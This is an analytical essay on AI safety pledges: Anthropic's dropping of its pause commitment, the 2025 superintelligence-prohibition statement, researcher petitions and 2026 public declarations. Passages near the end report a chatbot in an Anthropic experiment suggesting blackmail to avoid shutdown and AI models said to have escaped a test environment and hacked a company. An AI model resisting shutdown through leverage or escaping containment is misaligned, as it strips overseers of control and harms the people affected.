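Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, is the best-known source for the view that Anthropic had bound itself. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (April 2026), quotes him as saying that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so he could not steer towards the Sirens when he heard them. Habryka says employees also told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

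As evidence, Habryka pointed to a public exchange from 2023. A critic complained that the policy "does not make it clear under what conditions it would actually pause". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that "it seems clear that you just haven't read Anthropic's RSP". He quoted the sentence in bold type and added that "the security conditions could trigger a pause all on their own". After the 2026 change, Hubinger said he had claimed only that the policy clearly stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them.

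The exchange supports Hubinger more than his critics acknowledge, because the critic had asked about conditions and Hubinger addressed them. However, he also wrote that Anthropic "commits to pausing", and readers don't expect a company to withdraw a commitment before keeping it requires any sacrifice.

Habryka was not persuaded in 2023 either. He replied that Anthropic could carry out its list of security measures whenever it liked, so he did not see how they would ever force it to pause. Hubinger thought there was a reasonable chance that they would. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market probability of such a pause was about zero.

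The account of Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, is more useful than Habryka's. Habryka's conversations were private, and he is a critic who wants Anthropic to stop building more powerful models. Thomas had no such motive, and he was criticising his own employer and himself. He thought Habryka had taken Hubinger's remarks out of context, and he considered the new policy an improvement. But he also wrote that the atmosphere at Anthropic, much of the 2023 text and many employees' statements had conveyed "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than made sense, and he included himself among the employees who had acted poorly.

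Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025. He maintains that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that he never expected such policies to lead to a voluntary pause. He wanted them to make companies work harder on safeguards, to try out rules that governments could later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. He also accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself, and that Anthropic is responsible for that. Habryka and Thomas both say Karnofsky himself has been consistent.

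Anthropic's official statements are harder to reconcile with his account. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to a British government initiative, described the company's protocols as ones "we are unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic wrote that the previous policy had applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That is wrong about the 2024 version, which had a footnote on this subject. But if Anthropic itself described the old promise as unconditional, it was reasonable for other readers to take it that way.

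Journalists read the old policy as a pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* opens by reporting that Anthropic had "dropped its pledge to pause development". TIME, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, called it the central pledge of the company's main safety policy. Both made the old standard sound stricter than it was. Semafor wrote that Anthropic would stop unless it could be certain that AI would be safe, a certainty nobody could have promised, and TIME wrote that the company had to guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Anthropic had promised to complete a set of procedures.

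The journalists were right on the main point. Anthropic had removed the commitment it once singled out for the British government, although Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME, "I don't think we're making any kind of U-turn."

### Judging the promise by its text

On a literal account, a company breaks a promise if it doesn't do what it said it would do when that falls due. The charge that Anthropic broke its promise then depends on three premises.

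**Anthropic promised to pause under stated conditions.** This is true of the 2023 and 2024 versions, though the 2024 promise had a large exception.

Nobody has shown that the conditions for a pause arose while Anthropic's promise was in force, though the company may have been getting close to them. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it removed the promise, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing that threshold would not have forced a pause by itself, but it would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. Anthropic ran the assessment, so outsiders have to take its word for most of this.

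The policy allowed Anthropic to withdraw the promise, since it had a revision procedure and the board approved the change. However, the 2024 version committed Anthropic to publishing changes before they took effect, and Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect. This was at most a trivial breach. The new version promises publication "prior to or on its effective date".

So Anthropic did not break the promise to pause as it was written. But this defence makes the promise a weak one. If Anthropic could withdraw it at any time, the company had promised only to follow a procedure and announce the result. That is worth something, and Karnofsky says that the revision took about a year of hard work. But Anthropic did not present the policy to the public as such a limited promise.

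### Judging it by the expectations Anthropic created

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), explains promises by the expectations they create. On his account it does not much matter whether anybody says "I promise". In simplified form, a person has to do what she has led someone else to expect if:

1. she voluntarily led him to expect that she would do it unless he agreed to let her off;
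2. she knew that he wanted to be sure of it;
3. she acted in order to make him sure, and had good reason to think she had succeeded;
4. each of them knew all this about the other;
5. he has not released her, and she has no special justification for doing otherwise.

Anthropic clearly led people to expect a pause if its safeguards fell behind. It did so in bold type, in its response to the British initiative and, if Habryka and Thomas are right, in many conversations. It also acted as though the policy bound it, publicly admitting in October 2024 that it had completed a round of tests three days late.

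Readers knew Anthropic could revise the policy, but they still had reason to expect it to keep the promise to pause. In 2023 Anthropic had told them to expect mostly small revisions, and a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency. Without that guidance, they could reasonably have expected a pause only for as long as the promise stayed in the policy. Anthropic called the policy a "living document" when it announced version 3.0, but that description doesn't prepare readers for the removal of the policy's main commitment.

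The company also knew that people wanted assurance. Habryka was asking because he believed Anthropic had already gone back on an earlier understanding that it would not advance AI capabilities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to regulation. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment and expected that people had used it to dismiss some critics. He disputed the point about regulation, saying the aim had been to get such commitments into law. Karnofsky said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what and who had made plans because of it.

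Anthropic fairly clearly meant to reassure people, because it wrote in 2023 that it was seeking to establish "clear expectations and accountability". Since it published the policy, Anthropic and its readers could each know what the other knew.

The policy gave some people more assurance than others. Someone who joined Anthropic in early 2024 because of the original policy had good reason to expect a pause whatever competitors did, but someone who studied the footnotes of the next version had less reason to expect one. Eliezer Yudkowsky said he had never had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy. On Scanlon's account, Anthropic therefore owed him little, because it had not given him the assurance that creates the duty.

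This last result is uncomfortable because it suggests a company can escape its obligations by becoming known for breaking them. Suppose a man who has failed to repay three loans promises to repay a fourth. His friend doesn't believe him but lends him the money anyway. Most people would say the man still owes it. If he does, expectations can't fully explain why promises bind, and Anthropic may have owed something even to its cynical readers.

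Releasing Anthropic from a public pledge is also complicated, because nobody can speak for everyone who relied on it. Habryka comes close to waiving the promise for himself. He thinks the old policy was unworkable, that Anthropic should never have published it, and that abandoning it was right. He wants Anthropic to stop, but for reasons other than the policy. He still thinks people should hold the company accountable, which is consistent because someone can support dropping a promise and still object to its having been made.

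Scanlon also describes a weaker duty to take reasonable steps to protect people from loss after leading them to rely on you. An early warning can be enough. Anthropic announced the change before any pause fell due, and Mowshowitz gives it credit for that. But according to Thomas, many staff could see early discussion of something like the new policy from January 2025. Two months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) again described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The board approved the change only shortly before the announcement, but by then outsiders had spent a year relying on a commitment that people inside the company were already thinking of dropping.

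On this account, then, Anthropic did break a promise to at least some people, unless it had a special justification.

### When keeping a promise would do harm

Anthropic justifies the removal by arguing that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky thinks some competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity. That is plausible, and none of the other leading companies has offered to pause with Anthropic.

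The claim about safety research depends on how long the pause would last. In 2023 Anthropic planned to spend any pause working on safeguards while customers kept using its existing models, so a pause of a few months would not have ended its research. But the safeguards for higher levels might take years. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) cites a report in which the research organisation RAND describes the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

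It is uncertain whether a pause would have influenced anyone else. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal of danger and could have prompted collective action. Karnofsky expects that Anthropic would have looked alarmist instead, because the evidence is ambiguous. For example, Anthropic's models pass most of its quick tests for biological risk, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either.

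These arguments support breaking the promise once a pause is due, but they don't explain why Anthropic changed the policy beforehand. The best reason for changing it early is that the promise could bias the company's own judgement. If finding a model dangerous would trigger a ruinous pause, the people assessing it have a strong reason to find it safe. Williams and Freund see a similar problem with keeping the promise and relying on the escape clause, since Anthropic would then have a reason to argue that it was adding little to the risk. They first criticised version 3.0, but concluded that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments nobody will follow. They were also less troubled than others because they had never thought a pause likely.

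They seem right about what Anthropic should have done in February 2026, but that doesn't settle what the company owes for having made the promise. Suppose a woman promises to drive a friend to the airport, and that morning her son breaks his arm. She is right to take her son to hospital, but she still owes her friend a phone call and perhaps the taxi fare. If she cancels instead because the traffic is bad, as it is every morning, her excuse is much weaker, because she knew about the traffic when she promised.

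Competition does little to justify removing the promise, because Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors and had specifically written that their dangerous models would not excuse its own. It can fairly say, however, that it expected governments to have done more by now. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged what the environment would be like. That makes the promise an understandable mistake, but some of the harm fell on the people who relied on it.

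Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could make up for this by pushing harder for regulation, since by its own argument only collective action can solve the problem, and by committing to a minimum level of staffing for its roadmap. The 2024 escape clause would have required Anthropic to invest significantly in making the case for regulation. Version 3.0 weakens that duty, requiring the company to report what it did to encourage regulation if it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that other companies create.

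### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act change

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. A company that ignores its framework, or makes materially misleading statements about following it, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

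No specific person or body has the power to enforce a pledge made to the public. California's law lets the state's attorney general enforce a company's published framework, so a company that departs from its framework can no longer defend itself by saying the framework was voluntary.

However, the company still chooses most of what goes into the framework. California requires it to describe its thresholds and safeguards, but not to promise a pause. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. For example, a company that has promised to stop training if a model reaches a certain threshold would break the law if a model reached it in March and training continued, but not if the company had deleted the promise in February and explained why. The law therefore enforces the framework's literal text but does little to protect the expectations that Scanlon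 writes about.

Anthropic also deals with its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, rather than in the Responsible Scaling Policy. The two differ in what they count as a catastrophe. Under California law, a catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic uses the term for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. Anthropic still describes this policy, which is its best-known safety policy and covers the worst dangers, as voluntary. Readers may not notice the difference between the two documents, because Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes both under a single heading.

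California's ban on misleading statements may reach further, because it covers a developer's statements about catastrophic risk and about how it manages that risk, not only those about its framework. Anthropic could be liable for knowingly misdescribing its safeguards in a risk report, even one it publishes voluntarily. It could lawfully change its plans and say so.

Anthropic rewrote its policy eight weeks after the Californian law took effect. It gave other reasons for the change, and its legal duties were in a separate document, so it had no obvious legal need to weaken the policy. Still, companies that can be fined for breaking a framework have a reason to promise only what they are confident they can do. A $1 million fine is just 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, so the prospect of a public case brought by the state is probably the stronger deterrent.

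## The 2025 calls to prohibit superintelligence, and why some who agreed would not sign

The pause letter of 2023 had a minimum length but no condition for ending the pause. When the same organisation published a new text on 22 October 2025, it dropped the length and added conditions. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which they want "not lifted before there is" both of these:

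1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
2. "strong public buy-in"

That is the whole statement. In a paragraph of context above it, the institute describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Its launch press release, now online as Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, requires only that the AI can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". A system that outperformed every lawyer, programmer and mathematician but managed long projects badly might meet the press release's definition but not the one in the context paragraph.

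### What it would take to lift the prohibition

Read strictly, the words "not lifted before" make both conditions necessary for lifting the ban but not sufficient, so someone who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence can sign. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI safety researcher, signed reluctantly. The institute lets signatories add a comment of up to 600 characters, and *Regardless of X, you can still just sign*, a post on LessWrong, quotes his. He had hesitated because the text "sounds like it would be ok" to build superhuman AI with some consensus and buy-in, which he thinks would often still be too dangerous, but he "technically" agreed with the wording.

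The drafters did not specify who would measure scientific consensus. A survey, a vote of national academies or a standing panel like the one on climate change could each be used, and the results might well differ. Suppose 850 of 1,000 machine learning researchers think superintelligence will be safe, but only 40 of 100 specialists in controlling advanced AI do. Counted together, 81 per cent think it will be safe, which sounds like a consensus, but most of the specialists, who study the problem most closely, do not. Somebody would also have to decide whether to count employees of AI companies, who know the systems best and have the most to gain.

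The phrase "will be done safely" also sets a stricter condition than "can be done safely". Scientists might agree that a method works and still doubt that a company in a hurry would follow it. And a consensus gives little assurance if the science is immature. Nate Soares, co-author of a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, signed with a comment comparing such a consensus to one among alchemists in the year 1100 about a potion of immortality.

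"Public buy-in" could mean a referendum, a vote in parliament or steady support in opinion polls, in one country or in all of them. At least one person who had signed the extinction statement declined to sign this one because of that condition. They commented on Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025) that they would happily have signed the first condition alone. Decades in California had made them sceptical of direct democracy, and they listed good things that the public had once opposed, including smallpox vaccination and seat belts. Someone replied that the text required only that humanity have some kind of say. The commenter accepted this, but still thought a vote was the most likely way to find out what people wanted.

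Soares had doubts about this condition too. He wrote that progress should not face "a public veto" and that leaders might need to act boldly without public support, but he thought the public was right to object to the current race. Anyone who saw only his name on the list would assume he accepted both conditions as written.

### Readings from "forever" to "not a ban"

One reader of Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* took the statement as an excuse to stop AI "more or less forever" and asked whether any technology had ever met its criteria. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* describes a ban on superintelligence "research", a word that does not appear in the statement.

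News reports mostly described the proposed prohibition as temporary. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) uses "halt" in the headline and "pause" in the text. Its headline also calls the signatories "tech leaders", though they included a former Irish president and the Duke of Sussex. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* used "moratorium".

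Stuart Russell, who had also tried to correct readings of the pause letter, rejected all of these terms. In the press release he said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Mowshowitz, who signed, read it as a call to stop anyone from building superintelligence under present conditions, but he did not think it asked for a pause in ordinary AI or for any particular law. He thought its purpose was to create common knowledge of how many people were opposed.

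Read literally, the statement calls for a ban with conditions for lifting it. People who agree on that meaning can still disagree about whether the ban would be permanent, because that depends on whether anyone ever meets the conditions. Russell's description is harder to reconcile with the word "prohibition", but it is not absurd. A law against selling untested medicines bans the sale of those medicines, yet few people would call it a ban on medicine. His description will look fair if researchers learn to make superintelligence safe within ten years, but if they never do, the critic who wrote "forever" will have been closer.

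### Who signed and who declined

The early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the actor Stephen Fry, evangelical leaders, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, both signed. The institute gathered these names before publication. Ishual, who wrote *Regardless of X, you can still just sign*, circulated the text in secret for months and believed the institute had secured some of the major signatories before it reached him.

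Max Tegmark, the institute's president, spoke with many of the first signatories and found that their reasons differed. Mullen saw loss of control over AI as a threat to national security. Bannon worried that American workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders worried about human dignity. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt seems to have had a different technology in mind. In the press release he complained about AI that would "groom our kids" and turn people into "slop junkies", and said this was what big technology companies meant by superintelligence. He may have been right about how some companies use the word, but a chatbot can do both of those things without being more capable than humans.

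The number of signatures grew from more than 800 on the first day to more than 50,000 when the Center for AI Safety reported on it. The official page later showed 71,390. That figure includes 5,000 from a parallel petition run by the campaign group Ekō, which appeared to involve less checking, as plex (2025) noted in a forum post, *Statement on Superintelligence*. PauseAI gives more than 110,000, presumably a more recent count.

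Tegmark personally invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign, and none did, though three of them had signed the extinction statement. An executive can agree that a danger deserves attention and keep building, but signing a call for a prohibition would have come close to promising to stop.

Tegmark welcomed the split. He wanted the public to see that people worried about AI fall into two camps, one trying to build superintelligence first and safely, the other opposed to racing at all. Several readers complained that he was turning a range of opinions into two hostile sides. Ishual told people they could sign regardless of their camp. Since one organiser treated signing as taking a side and the other did not, readers cannot learn much from a signature.

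### Turning the sentence into a law

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thought the text could not become good policy. In the podcast debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, he argued that prohibiting superintelligence would require a law that defined it, and he thought any definition would cover systems that people want. He imagined a future model that had solved the open problems of mathematics and was a better lawyer and programmer than anyone alive. He did not think such a model would be inherently dangerous.

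Ball also thought the first condition was circular, because researchers would have to build at least large parts of superintelligence to learn whether it is safe, and the prohibition would forbid that. Governments would then have to authorise a single group to do the work, creating a monopoly that could itself be dangerous. He said online that he would have kept quiet if the text had simply been "we shouldn't do this ever". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he had assumed that the drafters added the conditions to appeal to people like Ball.

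Boaz Barak of OpenAI declined to sign for similar reasons. He pointed out that nobody had agreed on what superintelligence is, let alone how working towards it differs from working on AI in general. He also feared that a prohibition would drive development into secrecy.

Tegmark replied in the debate that a law need not mention superintelligence at all. Regulators make drug companies run trials and show the results to independent experts. They did not respond to thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, by banning medicines that cause babies to be born without limbs. An AI company could similarly be required to show that its system would not help terrorists build biological weapons or escape human control.

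This may be sensible, but as Ball pointed out, it is a licensing system. It also differs from what people signed. A panel of experts could approve a superintelligence that met neither of the statement's conditions, because most of the public opposed it and many scientists still feared it. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, that companies make a good quantitative case that a system would not overthrow the US government.

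He also replied that the vagueness was "not a bug, but a feature", because agreement creates the political will for a law and the details can be drafted afterwards. People agreed that there should be a law against child pornography, he said, before experts worked out who counts as a child and what counts as pornography.

He is right that citizens can ask for a law without being able to write one, but the analogy with child pornography is weaker than it looks. People who disagreed about borderline cases of child pornography could all point to clear ones. Nobody can yet point to a superintelligence, and Ball and Tegmark disagree even about the central case, whether a system far better than people at most intellectual work would be dangerous at all. Leaving the definition until later therefore postpones part of the main argument.

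Researchers have since drafted an international agreement that would put such a prohibition into effect, potentially for decades. So people can turn the one-sentence statement into policy, but only by making choices its signatories never saw. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026), Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, was still asking governments to act.

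### The researchers who agreed and still said no

Around the same time, a smaller group was collecting signatures for a separate statement. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Ishual and Bagiński had argued that people who work on AI safety and privately want a ban should say so publicly. The researcher Lucius Bushnaq responded that he supported "some form of global ban or pause". The group then privately circulated a short statement of roughly this view among people who had done technical safety research, mostly outside the leading companies. They wanted a sentence that politicians and the public could remember. Some researchers agreed with the statement but declined to sign it, so the group published responses to their reasons for not signing.

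One complaint was that a term in the statement was ambiguous. The organisers replied that any short text for a large coalition will have this problem, and that changing a word would mean going back to everyone who had already signed. That explains why they were reluctant to edit the text, but a researcher still wouldn't know what she was endorsing. If the ambiguous term determines which AI systems the ban covers, she has a good reason to refuse to sign.

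Some objected to a "permanent ban", or to the lack of any mechanism for lifting one. The organisers replied that the text did not use the word "permanent" and that politicians can repeal any ban. They expected repeal to follow from scientific consensus and popular support, much as in the institute's statement. They also conceded that a ban might outlast the reasons for it, as they thought had happened with nuclear power. This answered the objection about permanence but only partly answered the one about lifting. The organisers wanted a ban at least as hard to overturn as the one on human cloning, which will not reassure a researcher who worries about being stuck with a ban.

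The institute's statement does say when its prohibition could end, and Ishual later recommended it partly because it met such objections. But the added words put off Ball and the Californian, and nearly put off Benson-Tilsen.

Many researchers who agreed would not sign because they preferred their own wording. The organisers reasonably replied that a researcher could sign the shared sentence and publish a better one the same day, much as Soares did with the institute's statement. They also asked people who had already spoken publicly whether, if somebody compiled a list of those who had expressed support for a ban, they would ask to have their names removed. Anyone who would stay on that list has little reason to refuse to sign over style.

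A researcher might also strongly agree with the core of the statement but find that it misrepresented her views. The organisers accepted this as a good reason not to sign, though they asked people to weigh it against the value of showing how many experts agreed. Benjamin Rosman applied a looser standard to the pause letter, which he signed because he thought it was right on average.

Others said that they were not really experts. The organisers suggested listing the roles each person had held, so that readers could judge for themselves. That works well for technical claims but less well for a ban, because someone who understands how AI systems fail may know nothing about treaties. The organisers thought that "expert power" covered only a small range of statements, and that researchers were not qualified to time a pause. A researcher who said that policy needed more thought than facts did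 was applying the same principle a little more strictly.

The last main objection was that people who work on AI safety have limited political capital and should save it, perhaps until after a catastrophe. The organisers replied that a crisis helps only those who have prepared for it, and that silence lets others describe support for a ban as a fringe view. They also doubted that signing would use up any capital. But Mowshowitz wrote that opponents had used the 2023 pause letter for years to attack anyone who warned about advanced AI, including people who had never wanted a pause. The organisers, however, had found the extinction statement useful in conversation more than two years later. The political risk of signing seems to depend on the text, which is a reason to word statements carefully rather than to sign none.

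In the comments on *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, a researcher at Google DeepMind doubted that a ban was politically possible and expected that calling for one would either go unnoticed or cost him influence at work. A critic answered that politicians look to the companies for signs of danger, and that even 12 respected people speaking up inside one laboratory could change what their colleagues felt able to say. Neither had much evidence, and the effect of speaking out probably varies by employer.

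### Write the text first, or ask first

A commenter told the organisers that they had caused much of the trouble by writing a statement and then asking researchers to sign it. Researchers try to say exactly what they believe, while organisers think about the public, so they will naturally want different wording. The commenter advised asking the most important researchers what they could sign, drafting something to fit, and revising it until nobody had a major objection.

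Suppose ten researchers all favour some kind of ban. Four would sign "Governments should ban superintelligence", and eight would sign "Governments should ban or pause superintelligence until it is safe". An organiser who asks the researchers before settling on the wording will find the second sentence and get eight signatures instead of four. But if she insists on all ten, she may end up with a statement that the heads of the AI companies could also sign, such as "Governments should take superintelligence seriously".

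In the comments on Ishual and Bagiński's post, an OpenAI employee who opposed any general ban or pause on AI wrote that he would "happily support a preemptive ban on dangerous ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Another commenter was willing to back a "well-implemented" ban of that kind. Adding these qualifiers would have won the organisers two more supporters, but everyone could then have decided privately which systems were dangerous and which bans were well implemented.

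Ishual called the commenter's method great but difficult, and defended instead persuading people to say publicly what they already believed in private. Starting with a text suits a campaign, because the demand stays fixed and supporters know what they are joining. The organisers of the researchers' statement, however, mainly wanted to show the public what experts thought, so it made more sense to consult the experts before writing it.

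### Signing only if others sign

An employee of a leading AI company told Tegmark that he would have signed the institute's statement if he had not feared for his career. Barak encouraged any colleague who agreed with the statement to sign it, and said he knew of nobody at OpenAI who had suffered for signing a petition in favour of SB 1047. Another reader pointed out that Barak could not promise how future managers would behave.

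Tegmark offered to let such people sign conditionally. They could email him to say that they would sign if five or ten colleagues did, or whatever number they chose. The organisers of the researchers' statement suggested something similar.

Conditional signing can win signatures that a letter would otherwise not get. In the earlier example of five employees, Ana signed and the rest held back because each was waiting for between two and four others. If all five privately tell an organiser how many others they need, she can see that five signatures would satisfy everyone. She then publishes the names together, so nobody has to sign before enough others have. The employees do have to trust her, because a leak would expose people who had agreed to be named only alongside others.

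A proposal posted on LessWrong in May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, applies the idea to a work stoppage. Each researcher would promise to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months if at least N employees of each frontier laboratory signed. The proposal leaves both numbers open and provisionally lists seven laboratories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Researchers could keep the promise by taking leave, walking out, or working only on safety.

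The author wanted to first survey researchers on what version of the pledge they could accept. A website would then check that each signatory worked at one of the laboratories and keep the names secret until enough people had signed. Until then, it would publish a running total for each laboratory without naming the laboratory. The plan was inspired by a moratorium among biologists who had stopped trying to create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

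Requiring N signatories from each laboratory means that no company's staff would stop work while a rival's carried on, but it also gives the most reluctant workforce a veto. If N were 50, and 200 people signed at each of six laboratories but only 49 at the seventh, none of the 1,249 signatories would stop work. The author recognised that Chinese employees might face government scrutiny as well as the loss of their jobs, and asked whether a version without them would be worthwhile. Many foreign researchers in the United States would have 60 days to find a new visa sponsor if they were dismissed. The author also knew of no risk-free way to confirm where somebody works without the employer finding out.

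The author thought that even an untriggered pledge would be a stronger signal than an open letter, because people would be offering to make a real sacrifice. That depends on how likely they think they are to have to make it. If a researcher would lose 100 units of whatever she values by walking out, and she sees a 1 per cent chance of having to do so, her expected loss from promising is about 1 unit, apart from the risk of a leak. If nobody expected the threshold to be reached, signing the pledge would be only slightly more of a sacrifice than signing anything else.

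The author also expected failure to be useful, since it would show that researchers are reluctant to act and that governments should not leave the industry to regulate itself. But a low total would be hard to interpret. Researchers might have stayed away because they saw no danger, did not trust the website, or doubted that a stoppage would achieve anything. One commenter suggested that progress might depend more on computing power than on researchers. The author replied that the laboratories still needed their staff, but agreed that it might soon be too late for a walkout to make a major difference.

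## Declarations the general public was asked to sign in 2026

In 2026, campaigners sought signatures from people who come across AI petitions on their phones. Most of these people don't know the subject well enough to object to individual words, unlike the researchers who declined to sign a ban in 2025. The Future of Life Institute published the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March. Ekō, which had run a parallel petition for the 2025 statement, built a new petition around the Declaration and set a target of one million names. By the autumn, video creators were asking their audiences to sign a separate, much shorter text, the Team Human statement.

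### What visitors find on each page

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) opens with a van Gogh painting of a grape harvest and the names of Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Mustafa Suleyman, "and 904 more". It then gives a preamble and 33 principles under five headings. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, says the text came out of several workshops and a final meeting in New Orleans that January. About 90 people attended, among them church leaders, union representatives and right-wing commentators. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), none of them knew who else had been invited until they walked in.

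At the end of the Declaration, the Future of Life Institute invites "organizations and prominent individuals" to sign and offers everyone else a mailing list. It asks signatories for their role and employer. It also asks for an institutional email address if possible, a sensible precaution after false names appeared in 2023.

The page also gives a total of 313 organisations. The list includes the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, a business called Snowgorilla Media and an entry that reads only "Self". Several names, such as the Transparency Coalition, appear twice, so the true number is probably a little lower.

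The public can sign the Declaration through Ekō. Its main page, *Stop the Race to Replace Humans*, accuses Elon Musk and Sam Altman of racing to "conquer AI first", links to the full text and invites readers to sign. Ekō also runs the petition under other titles, including *Real Life Beats Fake AI* (2026) and *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026). One version of *Say No To Reckless AI* has a two-sentence paragraph expanding on a single line above the signing form: "Humanity shouldn't adapt to artificial intelligence, artificial intelligence should adapt to humanity."

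Signatories give Ekō their full name, email address and country. They must be at least 16, and they can opt out of later messages and calls. Ekō plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers, regulators and technology executives.

People may sign for quite different reasons. One version of *Say No To Reckless AI* begins with off-switches and another with the lack of laws. On Change.org, *Sign If You Agree* promotes the same Declaration but starts with control over personal data, and lists only the five headings of the 33 principles.

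Ekō also changes the content in places. It tells readers that some of the most powerful AI systems are "explicitly designed to resist being stopped", but gives no example. The corresponding principle in the Declaration is that nobody should design such systems, and its signatories did not claim that anybody had. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down, but that does not show it was designed to resist being stopped.

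Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* can be read in ten seconds. The first sentence is an assertion: "AI is moving faster than our ability to control it." In the second, the signatories join "a chorus of experts" in calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Team Human asks for a name, email address and country, and for a postcode so that it can send the signature to the person's representative. The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, has promised to deliver the signatures in Washington and Brussels.

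The page goes on to set out a much fuller plan. Governments would track the specialised chips used to build frontier AI, the United States and China would agree to slow down together, and an international watchdog would check that they had. Team Human also writes that "we join" those who want no smarter-than-human AI until scientists and the public agree to it, which is a prohibition that someone who wants a slowdown may not support. A signatory has endorsed only the two sentences, but a lawmaker who looks up the campaign could easily assume she supports the whole plan.

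The creators give reasons as varied as those of the 2023 pause letter's signers. The maker of the channel Joseph's Machines cites AI models that escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked a real company. Lindsay Nikole signed to protect the environment, and Jenny Hoyos to fight misinformation. A slowdown is best suited to the first worry. It would do little about misinformation, since anyone can already make convincing fakes with existing models.

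### What a person who read only Ekō's summary has endorsed

Ekō's summary makes five claims:

1. AI should adapt to people, and people should not have to adapt to AI.
2. AI should serve people without replacing or diminishing them.
3. Governments and technology companies should protect dignity, creativity, work and relationships.
4. They should hold powerful AI companies accountable.
5. They should invest in technology that genuinely improves people's lives.

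The table sets the Declaration's 33 principles, in shortened form, beside whatever comes closest to them in the summary.

| Heading in the Declaration | Its principles | Closest words in Ekō's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | People stay in control and choose what to delegate; people can understand and override AI; no superintelligence without scientific consensus and public buy-in; off-switches; no systems that can copy or improve themselves, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction; independent review before development where control is in doubt; honesty about what systems can do | AI "should adapt to humanity" |
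| Avoiding concentration of power | No monopolies; shared benefits; no bailouts or exemptions from oversight; AI that solves real problems; democratic support for major transitions; no locking in of humanity's future | "hold powerful AI companies accountable"; technology that "genuinely improves people's lives" |
| Protecting the human experience | No supplanting of family, friendship or faith; no exploiting children; no stunting their growth; tests of chatbots for psychological harm before release; labels on AI content; AI that identifies itself as artificial; no addiction through manipulation | protect "dignity" and "relationships" |
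| Human agency and liberty | No legal personhood for AI, and no systems that deserve it; trustworthy AI; no curtailing of liberty; control over personal data; no exploiting of mental states; AI that empowers its users | AI that serves people without "diminishing" them |
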